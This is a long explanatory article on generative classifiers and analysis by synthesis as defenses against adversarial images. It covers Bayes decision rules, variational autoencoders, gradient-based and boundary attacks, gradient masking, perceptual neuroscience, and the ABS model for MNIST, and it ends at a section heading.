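# Analysis by synthesis and generative classifiers as defenses against adversarial images

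## Classifying by which class model explains the image best

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or various animals and vehicles. Neural networks do this very accurately, but small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels, often invisible to people, can make them fail. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognizes a tiger cat but labels it a bus after a slight change to the pixels.

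Generative classifiers are one proposed defense against adversarial images. A generative classifier learns how images of each class are distributed and labels a new image with the class whose model explains it best. The method is called *analysis by synthesis* when the classifier searches for the causes from which a model would best reproduce the image. Since 2018 several groups have claimed that such classifiers resist adversarial changes, and others have disputed both the measurements and the reasoning.

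The usual classifier is discriminative. It takes in pixels and outputs $p(y|x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the image $x$, without modeling what images look like. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes generative and discriminative models as working in opposite directions. In the world, an image starts with an object, which has a three-dimensional shape, which is then projected onto a grid of pixels. A generative model follows this order from cause to pixels, while a discriminative model goes backwards, from pixels straight to the label.

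### From Bayes' formula to a label

Bayes' formula turns a set of class models into a classifier. Write $p(x|y)$ for the probability density that the model of class $y$ gives to image $x$, and $p(y)$ for the prior, the share of images that belong to class $y$. Then

$$p(y|x) = \frac{p(x|y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class comes out on top. Taking logarithms of what remains gives the decision rule:

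$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big[\log p(x|y) + \log p(y)\big].$$

The prior is easy, since one can count labels in the training data. All the difficulty sits in $p(x|y)$, the likelihood.

Take two classes, A and B, with equal priors. Suppose that the model of class A gives an image a log-likelihood of −1,200 nats and the model of class B gives it −1,206. (A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits.) The posterior probability of A is

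$$p(A|x) = \frac{e^{-1200}}{e^{-1200}+e^{-1206}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}} \approx 0.9975.$$

The two log-likelihoods differ by only half a percent, but the classifier assigns near certainty to one class because the posterior depends only on the difference between them. Adding 1,000 nats to both would not change the posterior, so any modelling error that the two classes share cancels out. An error of seven nats that affects only class A reverses the decision, and so does an attacker who can shift the difference by that much.

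With more than two classes, the same calculation is a softmax, the function that most neural classifiers already apply to their final scores. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) point out in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that existing attack software therefore runs directly on a generative classifier. They also point out that the scores before the softmax, which have no clear meaning in a discriminative network, are the log-probabilities of the image and label together in a generative one, so a defender can use them to reject inputs that look improbable under every class.

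Modelling images is harder than separating them, and for years this made generative classifiers less accurate than discriminative ones. Kingma and Welling note that a generative model makes stronger assumptions about the data, and that when those assumptions are wrong (as they nearly always are, to some degree) and data are plentiful, a discriminative model will typically make fewer errors. Two of the generative classifiers that Li and colleagues built scored below 50% on unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The gap had nearly closed by 2021, when *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, by Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, reported 95.04% on the same test, against 95.42% for an ordinary discriminative network.

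### How a model assigns a likelihood

Perhaps the best-known generative classifier, naive Bayes, treats every pixel as independent of the others once the class is known. For images this is hopeless, since neighbouring pixels nearly always resemble each other. Modern methods get around the problem with a *latent-variable model*. It assumes that a short vector $z$, the latent code, lies behind each image. The code might capture the slant and thickness of a handwritten 7, though nobody tells the model what to store there. The model draws $z$ from a simple prior $p(z)$, usually a standard normal distribution, and a neural network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$. To get the likelihood of an image one has to add up the contributions of every possible code:

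$$p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz.$$

No formula solves this integral when the decoder is a neural network, and no efficient method estimates it well. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), Kingma and Welling proposed what became the standard way out, the *variational autoencoder*. It adds a second network, the encoder, which looks at an image and outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$ over the codes that might have produced it. With the encoder in hand, one can derive a computable bound. For any code $z$ it is true that $p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x)$, so averaging over codes from the encoder changes nothing:

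$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(z|x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z|x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z|x)}{p(z|x)}\right].$$

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's guess lies from the true distribution over codes. It is never negative. Dropping it leaves something that cannot exceed $\log p(x)$, the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO. Splitting $p(x,z)$ into $p(x|z)\,p(z)$ shows what the bound consists of:

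$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \le \log p(x).$$

The first part, the reconstruction term, measures how well the proposed codes reproduce the image. If the decoder outputs a normal distribution around a predicted image, this term is the squared distance between the image and the prediction, scaled and with its sign reversed. The second part, the prior-matching term, penalizes codes that are unlikely under the prior. Without this penalty, a class model could use bizarre codes to reproduce almost any image.

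To build a classifier, one trains a model of this kind for each class (or one model that takes the label as an extra input) and compares the bounds instead of the likelihoods. The gap between bound and likelihood is the KL term that the derivation dropped, and it can differ between classes. In the example above, the image would be assigned to B if the bound were tight for B but seven nats too low for A. An attacker can also mislead the encoder, because it is a neural network. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) therefore discard the encoder after training their model, ABS, and search for the best code for each test image.

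Other generative models compute or bound the likelihood differently. A normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that maps images to a simple distribution, gives the exact likelihood. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step, and researchers can use its denoising errors to calculate a bound on the likelihood.

Raw log-likelihoods grow with the number of pixels, so researchers usually report *bits per dimension*, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number $D$ of pixel values.

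$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} = -\frac{\ln p(x)}{D \ln 2}$$

A lower score is better, and image size does not distort the comparison because the measure is an average over dimensions, as *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) explains. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the score as the number of bits that a compression scheme based on the model would need for each colour value. For CIFAR-10 the divisor is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, so the 3.11 scored by the classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues comes to about 9,550 bits for a whole image. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes only 3.3 bits. If the image in the two-class example had 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, the two models would score 2.208 and 2.219, and rounding to one decimal would hide the difference that decides the label.

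Likelihood figures like these can be meaningless when a continuous density is fitted to raw pixel values, because those values are whole numbers and the density can grow without limit at them. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a little random noise to the pixel values first. The paper also shows that a good likelihood implies little about anything else, so sample quality, likelihood and accuracy each need a separate test. If an excellent model is mixed with a source of white noise so that 99% of the samples are noise, the log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats, while the scores of different models on CIFAR-10 can differ by thousands. The same mixture would still classify well, because the good component dominates the posterior for any real image.

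### Adversarial examples and threat models

An *adversarial example* is an altered image $x'$ that lies within a stated distance $\epsilon$ of a real image $x$ and that the classifier gets wrong. The definition assumes that an alteration of that size does not change the true class. That assumption is safe when $\epsilon$ is tiny and less safe when it is large.

Three distances are common. The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. These distances can differ greatly for the same change, so a defense that holds under one may well fail under another. On a 784-pixel digit with brightness between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.3 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.3, an L2 distance of 8.4 and an L0 distance of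 784. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three.

Any claim of robustness needs a *threat model*, which specifies what the attacker wants, may change and knows. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). With *white-box* access, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights and how the defense works. Only the random values that the defense draws afresh for each input may stay hidden, and the attacker still knows their distribution. A *black-box* attacker sees less, perhaps only the outputs. Carlini and colleagues take white-box access as the standard, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping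 the method secret.

They concede that small changes measured by L0, L2 or L-infinity poorly match what real attackers do, but they argue that a classifier that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail a more realistic one. Security is only one reason to study robustness. Worst-case testing also finds failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Robustness also measures how differently human and machine vision work, since the gap between them is far larger under attack than on ordinary images. This last reason matters a good deal for generative classifiers, whose proponents often hope for errors that make sense to people.

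*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after attacks that may change each image by no more than a stated distance. There are far too many permitted changes to try them all, so an attack can miss one that would fool the classifier. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on true robustness. Some researchers instead report the typical size of the smallest change that fools the classifier. Schott and colleagues note that each attack gives only an upper bound on this size too, so they run many attacks and keep the smallest successful change for each image.

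The benchmark that any new defense has to face is *adversarial training*. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set it out as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner step searches for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. In practice, this means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. In 2017, networks trained this way kept about 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. The network learns to withstand the changes in the set $S$ but gains much less against other kinds of change.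 A generative classifier is trained without any attacks, so any robustness it had might extend to all three distances at once.

### Attacks, and why a failed one proves little

Most attacks follow the gradient, which tells the attacker how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the permitted distance if it has strayed outside, and repeats. For the L-infinity distance the update is

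$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the move back inside. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that it kept arriving at similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary feedforward networks, so it is no guide to a classifier that runs a search of its own for every image.

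The *Boundary Attack* of Brendel and colleagues uses only the classifier's predicted label, not its gradients. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the border between right and wrong answers. At each step it tries a random sideways move and then a small move towards the original image, and it keeps the result only if the classifier is still wrong. On a standard ImageNet network, its typical squared change per pixel value was $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ for two strong gradient attacks, but it needs a very large number of queries.

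Some defenses are randomized, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. The attacker can respond by averaging the gradient over many independent draws of the randomness, a technique called *Expectation over Transformation*. This applies to generative classifiers too. Li and colleagues, for instance, estimate each class's likelihood from ten randomly drawn latent codes.

*Gradient masking* can make any gradient attack fail even though adversarial examples exist, because the defense's gradients are absent, noisy or misleading. For example, rounding a vulnerable classifier's output probabilities to 0 or 1 makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD has nothing to follow. The classifier is no more robust, since every label and every adversarial example stays the same. The Boundary Attack would work as well as before because it uses only the predicted labels.

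*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three causes of gradients that are useless to an attacker: operations with no usable derivative, randomness, and computations so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Generative classifiers can have all three. Some draw random codes or noise, and some run a long optimization for each image. Large differences in likelihood can also make the gradient vanish. If the right class leads by 200 nats of log-likelihood, the other class has a posterior of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero too. An attacker who knows to use the difference in log-likelihoods instead avoids this.

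Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. For example, when a step had no usable derivative, the attack ran the defense as normal but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The study also lists five warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, black-box attacks beat white-box attacks, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger permitted change does not help the attacker, and an attacker who may change the image without limit still sometimes fails.

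Defenders soon began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense did not mask gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the list does not cover every case and so cannot rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that the list might be incomplete.

A defense has to withstand *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of that defense. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, while a critic needs only one that does. Even a sincere adaptive evaluation can miss an attack that works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defenses they examined, including the generative classifier of Li and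 colleagues, although nearly all had already come with adaptive evaluations. They did this by using known techniques more carefully, and they doubt that anyone can automate the process. A failed attack is still the only evidence of robustness available without a mathematical proof, and it is stronger evidence the harder the attackers tried and the more closely they tailored the attack to the defense.

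### Why class models might be harder to fool

Researchers hope that generative classifiers will be harder to fool than discriminative networks because they must account for the whole image, while discriminative networks can ignore most of it. Suppose that in some training set a faint texture separates buses from cats. A discriminative network can base its whole decision on that texture, because nothing in its training penalizes it for ignoring wheels and windows. An attacker then needs to change only the texture. In a class model's score, the texture contributes only a few of many terms. If an attacker gives a bus the cat texture, the cat model must still account for the wheels and windows, and it will assign them very low probability. Schott and colleagues similarly argue that an image classified as a bus should contain the features of a bus. They also expect generative classifiers to handle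 meaningless noise better, because discriminative networks often label it with high confidence, while a good class model should assign it low probability.

Li and colleagues base this hope on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie far from the natural images of any class. If so, a model that measures closeness to each class should not be fooled by them. The argument holds only if the class models are accurate, and other researchers have challenged the conjecture with an artificial example built from spheres. The hope is also in tension with the arithmetic above, because a model that accounts for every pixel decides by a small difference between two large sums, and most of what goes into those sums is unrelated to the label.

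Schott and colleagues argue that separate class models provide real robustness on handwritten digits. Researchers working on normalizing flows and hybrid classifiers add a discriminative loss to make the approach accurate on photographs, and advocates of diffusion classifiers believe that denoising models can make it robust there too. Their critics reply that likelihood is the wrong basis for classifying natural images. Across these positions, researchers dispute whether the measured robustness survives attacks designed for the defense, and whether the images that still fool these classifiers also look ambiguous to people.

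## Perception as inference: where the idea comes from

The idea of recognizing an image by searching for its causes comes from the study of human perception. Different objects can cast the same image on the retina, as a small ball nearby and a large ball farther away can, and a single object casts different images as the light moves. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille, in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, call natural images objectively ambiguous and note that people still perceive shapes and materials quickly and reliably. In their view, the visual system does this by inferring which objects, in which positions and under which light, most probably produced the image.

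The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz gave this view its classic form in the 1860s. He held that the brain keeps an internal model of the world and works backwards from observations to causes, as the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* explains. He called the process unconscious inference. In *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, Zhaoping (2026) traces the idea back to Ibn al-Haytham's *Optics* and forward to "Analysis by synthesis", a 1959 paper on speech by Morris Halle and Kenneth Stevens. In speech recognition, the method is to generate the sound that a candidate sequence of phonemes would make, compare it with the incoming sound, and try another candidate if the two differ. Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* (1967) made the method part of a general account of perception.

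### Proposals and checks

*Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) gives the fullest statement of the idea for vision. It starts from the observation that small patches of an image are very ambiguous, often to the point where it is hard to tell whether they contain an edge, while whole objects are rarely ambiguous, because a pattern as complex as a face seldom arises by chance. The difficulty is getting from the ambiguous patches to the right object. For example, people who see the well-known black-and-white picture of a Dalmatian for the first time take a long while to find the dog, but people who already know it is there see it at once.

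Their main illustration uses letters. If pictures can contain only whole letters, there is hardly any ambiguity. If they can also contain bars and loose fragments, the same pixels can come from a B partly hidden behind a bar or from fragments that happen to line up with the bar. The choice between these explanations depends on their probabilities. When the bar is visible, the hidden B is more probable. When no bar is visible, the B would need an invisible white bar in front of it, so a chance alignment of fragments becomes more probable.

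No system can check every explanation of an image when the vocabulary of objects is large. Yuille and Kersten therefore propose two stages. Fast bottom-up processing finds edges, groups them into segments and uses them to propose objects. A top-down stage then tests how well each proposed object accounts for the image. In one of their examples, the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars, and the F is the best explanation because it accounts for almost all the features.

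They describe a working system for photographs, built by Tu, Zhu and colleagues. Its description $W$ of a scene divides the image $I$ into regions and gives each region a type (face, letter, texture or shading), a shape and further parameters. The system looks for the $W$ with the highest posterior probability $P(W|I)$, which is proportional to $P(I|W)\,P(W)$. It starts from some description and keeps proposing changes, such as splitting a region, merging two, moving a boundary or changing a region's type. Fast discriminative detectors determine the probability $q(W \to W')$ of proposing each change. The system then accepts the change with a probability that, in the standard form of this algorithm, is

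$$a(W \to W') = \min\left(1,\; \frac{P(W'|I)\; q(W' \to W)}{P(W|I)\; q(W \to W')}\right).$$

In one photograph, the face detector proposed a face in the bark of a tree. The generative models rejected it because a model of the tree explained the same pixels better.

If the system can reach every description, this rule makes it visit them in proportion to their posterior probability in the long run, whatever the detectors propose. The system should therefore be robust to attacks on its detectors, which change only $q$ and so only how soon it tries a given explanation. To change the final answer, an attacker has to make the wrong scene explain the image better than the right one, or delay the right proposal for longer than the system runs. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the generative models, and it disappears if the system skips the check.

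### One elastic model per digit

Researchers had already applied the same idea to handwritten digits in the 1990s. Hinton, Williams and Revow (1991) represented each digit as a flexible curve, and *Using generative models for handwritten digit recognition* (Revow, Williams and Hinton, 1996) describes a more developed version. Each of the ten digits has its own model, a smooth curve with at most eight control points. A 7 needs five points and a 1 needs three.

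To generate an image, the model first moves the control points away from their home positions by random amounts. This turns the standard 2 into somebody's particular 2, perhaps with a cusp where the standard one has a loop. Next it chooses a size, position, orientation, slant and elongation. It then places "beads" along the curve, each of which scatters ink around itself according to a normal distribution. Finally it draws the inked pixels one at a time, each from a randomly chosen bead or, with a small probability $\pi_n$, from anywhere in the image as noise. With $B$ beads and $N$ pixels, the probability of ink at pixel $k$ is

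$$P_k = \frac{\pi_n}{N} + \frac{1-\pi_n}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} P_{kb},$$

where $P_{kb}$ is the density of bead $b$ at that pixel.

Recognition runs this process in reverse. For each of the ten models, the program searches for the control points $X$ and the placement that minimize

$$E_{\text{tot}} = -\sum_k W_k \log P_k + \tfrac{1}{2}(X-H)^T\Sigma^{-1}(X-H) + \text{const},$$

where $H$ holds the home positions, $\Sigma$ describes how the digit usually varies, and the weights $W_k$ give every image the same total amount of ink. The first term penalizes ink that the curve does not explain. The second penalizes unusual deformations, without which a 1 could bend itself into a 7. These are the reconstruction and prior-matching terms of the variational autoencoder in an earlier form. The search starts from an undeformed curve with a few wide beads, and the program picks the digit whose fitted model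 best explains the image.

The noise term limits the harm a stray mark can do. If 10% of the ink is noise and the image has 256 pixels, $P_k$ can never fall below 1/2,560, so before weighting no inked pixel can lower a model's log-likelihood by more than about 7.8 nats, however far from the curve it lies. Ink that is far from all ten curves also lowers every model's log-likelihood by about the same amount, so its effect cancels when the program compares the models.

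Revow and colleagues wanted a recognizer that explains the image as well as labelling it. They complained that statistical recognizers sometimes confidently classify images that look nothing like a character. They wrote that training on junk images helps, but that it is hard to collect a good sample of the rare kinds. Schott and colleagues made much the same complaint about deep networks 22 years later. The elastic models needed far more computation than standard methods.

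These systems also did not always classify by likelihood alone. In a companion paper, *Using mixtures of deformable models to capture variations in hand printed digits*, the same researchers used a simple neural network to decide which fitted model was best. Mayraz and Hinton (2002), in *Recognizing Handwritten Digits Using Hierarchical Products of Experts*, replaced the hand-designed curves with learned features and again trained a separate model for each digit. Their models give only unnormalized probabilities, so each digit's log score is off by an unknown constant. Mayraz and Hinton also added a hierarchy of models for each digit to distinguish the classes better.

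### The argument from cortical feedback

Schott and colleagues kept the one generative model per digit and the search for the best fit at test time, but replaced the curves with learned decoders. In the first version of their paper, *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (2018), they also drew on neuroscience. The human visual cortex has many feedback connections, which run from later processing stages to earlier ones. They suggested that this feedback helps to estimate how likely a stimulus is given the causes that the cortex has inferred, and lets the brain suppress distracting patterns. The classifier is meant to do the same, although it too includes some discriminative fine-tuning. When the researchers retitled the paper, they removed the cortex from the abstract and based their case on measured robustness.

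The link between feedback and analysis by synthesis is older than that paper. Yuille and Kersten credit it to the mathematician David Mumford, who wrote about the role of loops between cortical areas in 1992, among others. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which activity fell in the primary visual cortex, V1, and rose in a higher area as people organized fragments into a whole object. The researchers interpreted this as a high-level hypothesis explaining away the incoming data.

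More recent work shows that feedback has strong effects. UCSF's *Role of Expectation in What We See Is Stronger Than Previously Thought* (2020) reports that neurons in the mouse visual cortex that received no direct input from the retina responded just as well to contextual signals from deeper in the brain. The neuroscientist Leopoldo Petreanu and his colleagues, in work reported by Neuroscience News, found abundant feedback connections to V1 in areas outside the lines that make up an object. They hypothesize that these connections silence the neurons there, which is closer to the muting idea.

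Neither result shows that the brain compares a synthesized image with the real one. *Adaptive and Iteratively Improving Recurrent Lateral Connections* (2019) calls the role of feedback still unknown and describes a rival account in which feedback directs attention rather than verifying anything. Someone looking for a red ball, for example, gives extra weight to red things and round things, and ordinary feedforward processing then recognizes the ball. The two accounts may still be compatible. *Top-Down Visual Attention from Analysis by Synthesis* (Shi, Darrell and Wang, 2023) shows mathematically that a system which reconstructs its input under a prior favouring certain objects will pick out those objects, much as attention does.

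### Does the brain have time to check?

People recognize many things so quickly that there seems to be no time for a cycle of guessing and checking. Researchers have traditionally held that visual processing is mostly feedforward for about the first 150 milliseconds. Yuille and Kersten accept that people make some categorical decisions too fast for a verification loop. They reply that the visual system can accept a strong enough bottom-up proposal without checking it.

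This answer is a problem for a defense against adversarial images, because a system that skips the check when a proposal is confident would not catch proposals that are confident but wrong.

Zhaoping argues that there is more time for checking than the traditional view allows. Her experiment uses pairs of dots, one black and one white, on a grey background. Some V1 neurons respond to such a pair as if it were tilted at right angles to its true direction. People see this false tilt in peripheral vision but normally not in the centre of the visual field. She argues that this is because later brain areas form hypotheses from an incomplete first signal and then retrieve more information from V1. They compare the V1 responses expected under each hypothesis with the actual responses and adjust that hypothesis's weight, mostly for the central field.

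Suppose the first signal gives one tilt a probability of 70% and the other 30%. If the additional V1 responses are nine times as probable under the second tilt, the odds become 0.7 to 2.7, and the second tilt has a probability of about 79%. If this is how central vision avoids the illusion, interrupting the feedback should bring the illusion back. Zhaoping showed the dots to 15 observers in central vision for between 10 and 100 milliseconds and then replaced them with a random pattern, so that only the pattern remained when any late feedback arrived. At 10 milliseconds the observers did significantly worse than chance on the mixed pairs, as they would if they saw the false tilt. At 100 milliseconds they were almost always right.

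She then fitted a model with a feedforward and a feedback signal to the results. The time constants were 16.6 milliseconds for the feedforward signal, 35.4 for feedback that confirms it and 90.2 for feedback that overturns it. Since the eyes usually rest on one point for about 200 milliseconds, she concludes that feedback dominates most of what people see when they look directly at something.

The behavioural data alone cannot establish that the later signal is feedback. A model with a single feedforward signal fitted much worse because it could not produce errors at short durations and correct answers at longer ones. But a second feedforward signal that arrived later than the misleading one would satisfy the same equations as Zhaoping's feedback. Anatomy gives her account some independent support: in marmosets, feedback from object-recognition areas to V1 is about ten times denser for the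 centre of the visual field than for the periphery. Yuille and Kersten would also object that theories of vision based on artificial stimuli like dot pairs generalize badly.

Even by Zhaoping's estimates, the brain has time for only a few rounds of feedback. She estimates that it needs about one round to confirm a first guess and probably several to overturn it. A classifier that runs a long optimization for every image works quite differently from the brain.

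The usual reply to the timing objection is *amortized inference*. A system does the slow search during training, by teaching a network to map an image directly to its probable causes, and at test time it only has to run the network. The encoder of a variational autoencoder is an example. For faces, Yildirim and colleagues (2020) trained a network to invert a three-dimensional graphics program in a single feedforward pass. They reported that it matched human judgments and responses in the face-processing areas of the primate brain better than the standard computer vision models they tested. Such a network recovers causes like shape and lighting without synthesizing anything at test time.

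Shi and colleagues use one round of feedback, because solving their reconstruction problem by iteration would take an extremely large amount of computation. They train a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to approximate the solution. The network processes the image once, reweights its output according to a goal, sends the result back through decoders and processes the image again. They found that training the features to generate images made the features worse at telling classes apart, so they let the reconstruction loss train only the decoders. They report better generalization to corrupted and adversarial images, but their network does not choose labels by comparing $p(x|y)$, so the result is weak evidence for generative classifiers.

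Amortization speeds up inference by reintroducing a feedforward network, which an attacker can fool. The test-time search of Schott and colleagues avoids this weakness, but it is less like a visual system that recognizes objects in a fraction of a second. A system could combine the two, as Yuille and Kersten suggest, with a network that proposes interpretations and a generative model that checks them. This would protect the system only to the extent that the generative model checks even the proposals in which the network is confident.

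### How far the analogy reaches

The argument from the brain also assumes that human vision is robust, but small perturbations can mislead people too. In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues reported adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and people with limited time to look (cited in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, 2024). The time limit fits Zhaoping's account, in which the first pass of human vision is easy to fool and later feedback corrects some of the errors. Her observers also made mistakes when their view was cut short. On her account, feedback doesn't correct errors in the periphery, where her illusion persists however long people look.

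Nobody knows how robust people would be against white-box attacks, because nobody can compute gradients for a human brain. Attacks on people have to use perturbations designed against other systems, so measured human robustness is only an upper bound on robustness to white-box attacks.

The models also differ in how they describe a scene. The system of Tu, Zhu and colleagues explains parts of one scene with several competing causes, so it can attribute pixels that looked like a face to a tree. A classifier with a single density $p(x|y)$ for the whole image has no separate model of the tree. Its latent code may mix the object with its pose, the lighting and the background, and anything the code fails to capture makes the class fit the image worse. MNIST mostly avoids this problem because each digit is a single pale shape on a black background. Yuille and Kersten warned that vision algorithms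 that work on artificial stimuli almost never generalize to natural images, and a photograph of a bus in a street has many more causes than a handwritten 7.

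## One variational autoencoder per class: the case made on MNIST

By 2018 one defense seemed to have made real progress on MNIST, the standard set of small greyscale handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was still 89% accurate when attackers could change the brightness of every pixel by up to 0.3. Schott and colleagues argued that this success was much narrower than it looked. They proposed ABS, which uses one variational autoencoder per digit, as a more broadly robust alternative.

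### Where adversarial training fell short

Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against L-infinity changes, so Schott and colleagues attacked it with L2 and L0 changes. An L2 change of 1.4 was typically enough to fool it, hardly more than the 1.1 that fooled an undefended network. It was weaker than the undefended network against L0 changes, typically fooled by four changed pixels rather than nine.

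Mądry and colleagues had reported a typical L2 distance above 5. The two figures differ because they come from different attacks. Within an L2 distance of 1.5, none of the gradient attacks Schott and colleagues tried reduced the network's accuracy below 88%, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, reduced it to 37%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming white-box attacks as one of the warning signs of gradient masking.

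The L-infinity result is also partly due to a peculiarity of MNIST. Most pixels are completely black or white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 undoes most changes of 0.3. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) on rounded images, and this "Binary CNN" had a typical L-infinity distance of 0.34, the same as the adversarially trained network. They concluded that adversarial training is not much better than rounding. That is fair for the typical distance but less so at the limit of 0.3, where the Binary CNN kept 64% accuracy and the adversarially trained network 88%. Rounding does not protect against an attacker who turns a pixel from black to white, and the Binary CNN did little better than an undefended network under L0.

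"Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST" proposed two conditions for calling MNIST solved. A model should classify at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly, and the altered images that fool it should start to look like another digit to people. No neural network had met both conditions, even though many researchers considered MNIST too easy.

Earlier defenses such as Defense-GAN and PixelDefend also used generative models. They learn what ordinary images look like, move each incoming image towards the nearest ordinary one, and then pass the result to a normal classifier. According to Schott and colleagues, such defenses fail because many adversarial images already look ordinary, so the first step has nothing to remove, and because the final classifier is as easy to fool as before. ABS has no such classifier, because it directly compares the image's likelihood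 under each of the ten class models.

### How ABS labels a digit

Each of the ten autoencoders trains only on images of its own digit. Its decoder turns a latent code of eight numbers into a 28 × 28 pixel image. The penalty for unlikely codes starts at ten times its normal weight and falls to normal over 50 passes through the data.

At test time ABS does without the encoder, which an attacker could fool, and searches for the best code directly. For each class $c$ it computes

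$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert G_c(z) - x\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 \right] + \text{const},$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the picture that decoder $c$ draws from code $z$ and $\sigma$ is the amount of pixel noise that the model assumes. The first term penalizes the squared difference between the drawn picture and the image. The second is what remains of the ELBO's prior-matching term when every code has the same fixed uncertainty.

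The formula uses a single best code, whereas the ELBO averages over many. Schott and colleagues chose this to simplify the search and avoid random sampling in the score. The search can still get stuck at a code that is only better than its neighbours, so ABS first tries 8,000 random codes for each class. It then takes 50 steps from the best one using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Eight thousand points are few in eight dimensions, about as many as in a grid with three points along each axis, so the search depends on the score changing smoothly between them.

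For each image, the search compares the input with 80,000 pictures decoded from random codes, then runs 500 optimization steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through a decoder. An ordinary network needs only one forward pass. Decoding the random codes once and storing the pictures would save some of this computation, since the codes do not depend on the image, but the optimization steps must be rerun for each image.

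The label is the class with the highest score. To turn the scores into probabilities, ABS uses a modified softmax:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \left(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\right)}.$$

The scale $\alpha$ and the small offset $\eta$ are the same for every class. Without the offset, only differences between scores matter, so an image that looks nothing like a digit can still be classified with near certainty if all the fits are terrible but one is somewhat better than the rest. The offset means that a class also needs a good fit in absolute terms to get a high probability. If the leading class's exponential is 80 times $\eta$ and the other nine are negligible, its probability is 81/90, or 90%. If it only equals $\eta$, the probability is 2/11, or 18%. If all ten exponentials are tiny compared with $\eta$, every class gets about 10%.

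Schott and colleagues chose $\eta$ so that the typical confidence on unaltered digits was 90%. The offset affects how the model responds to noise images but not its robust accuracy, because adding the same number to every class leaves the order of the classes unchanged.

### Binary ABS

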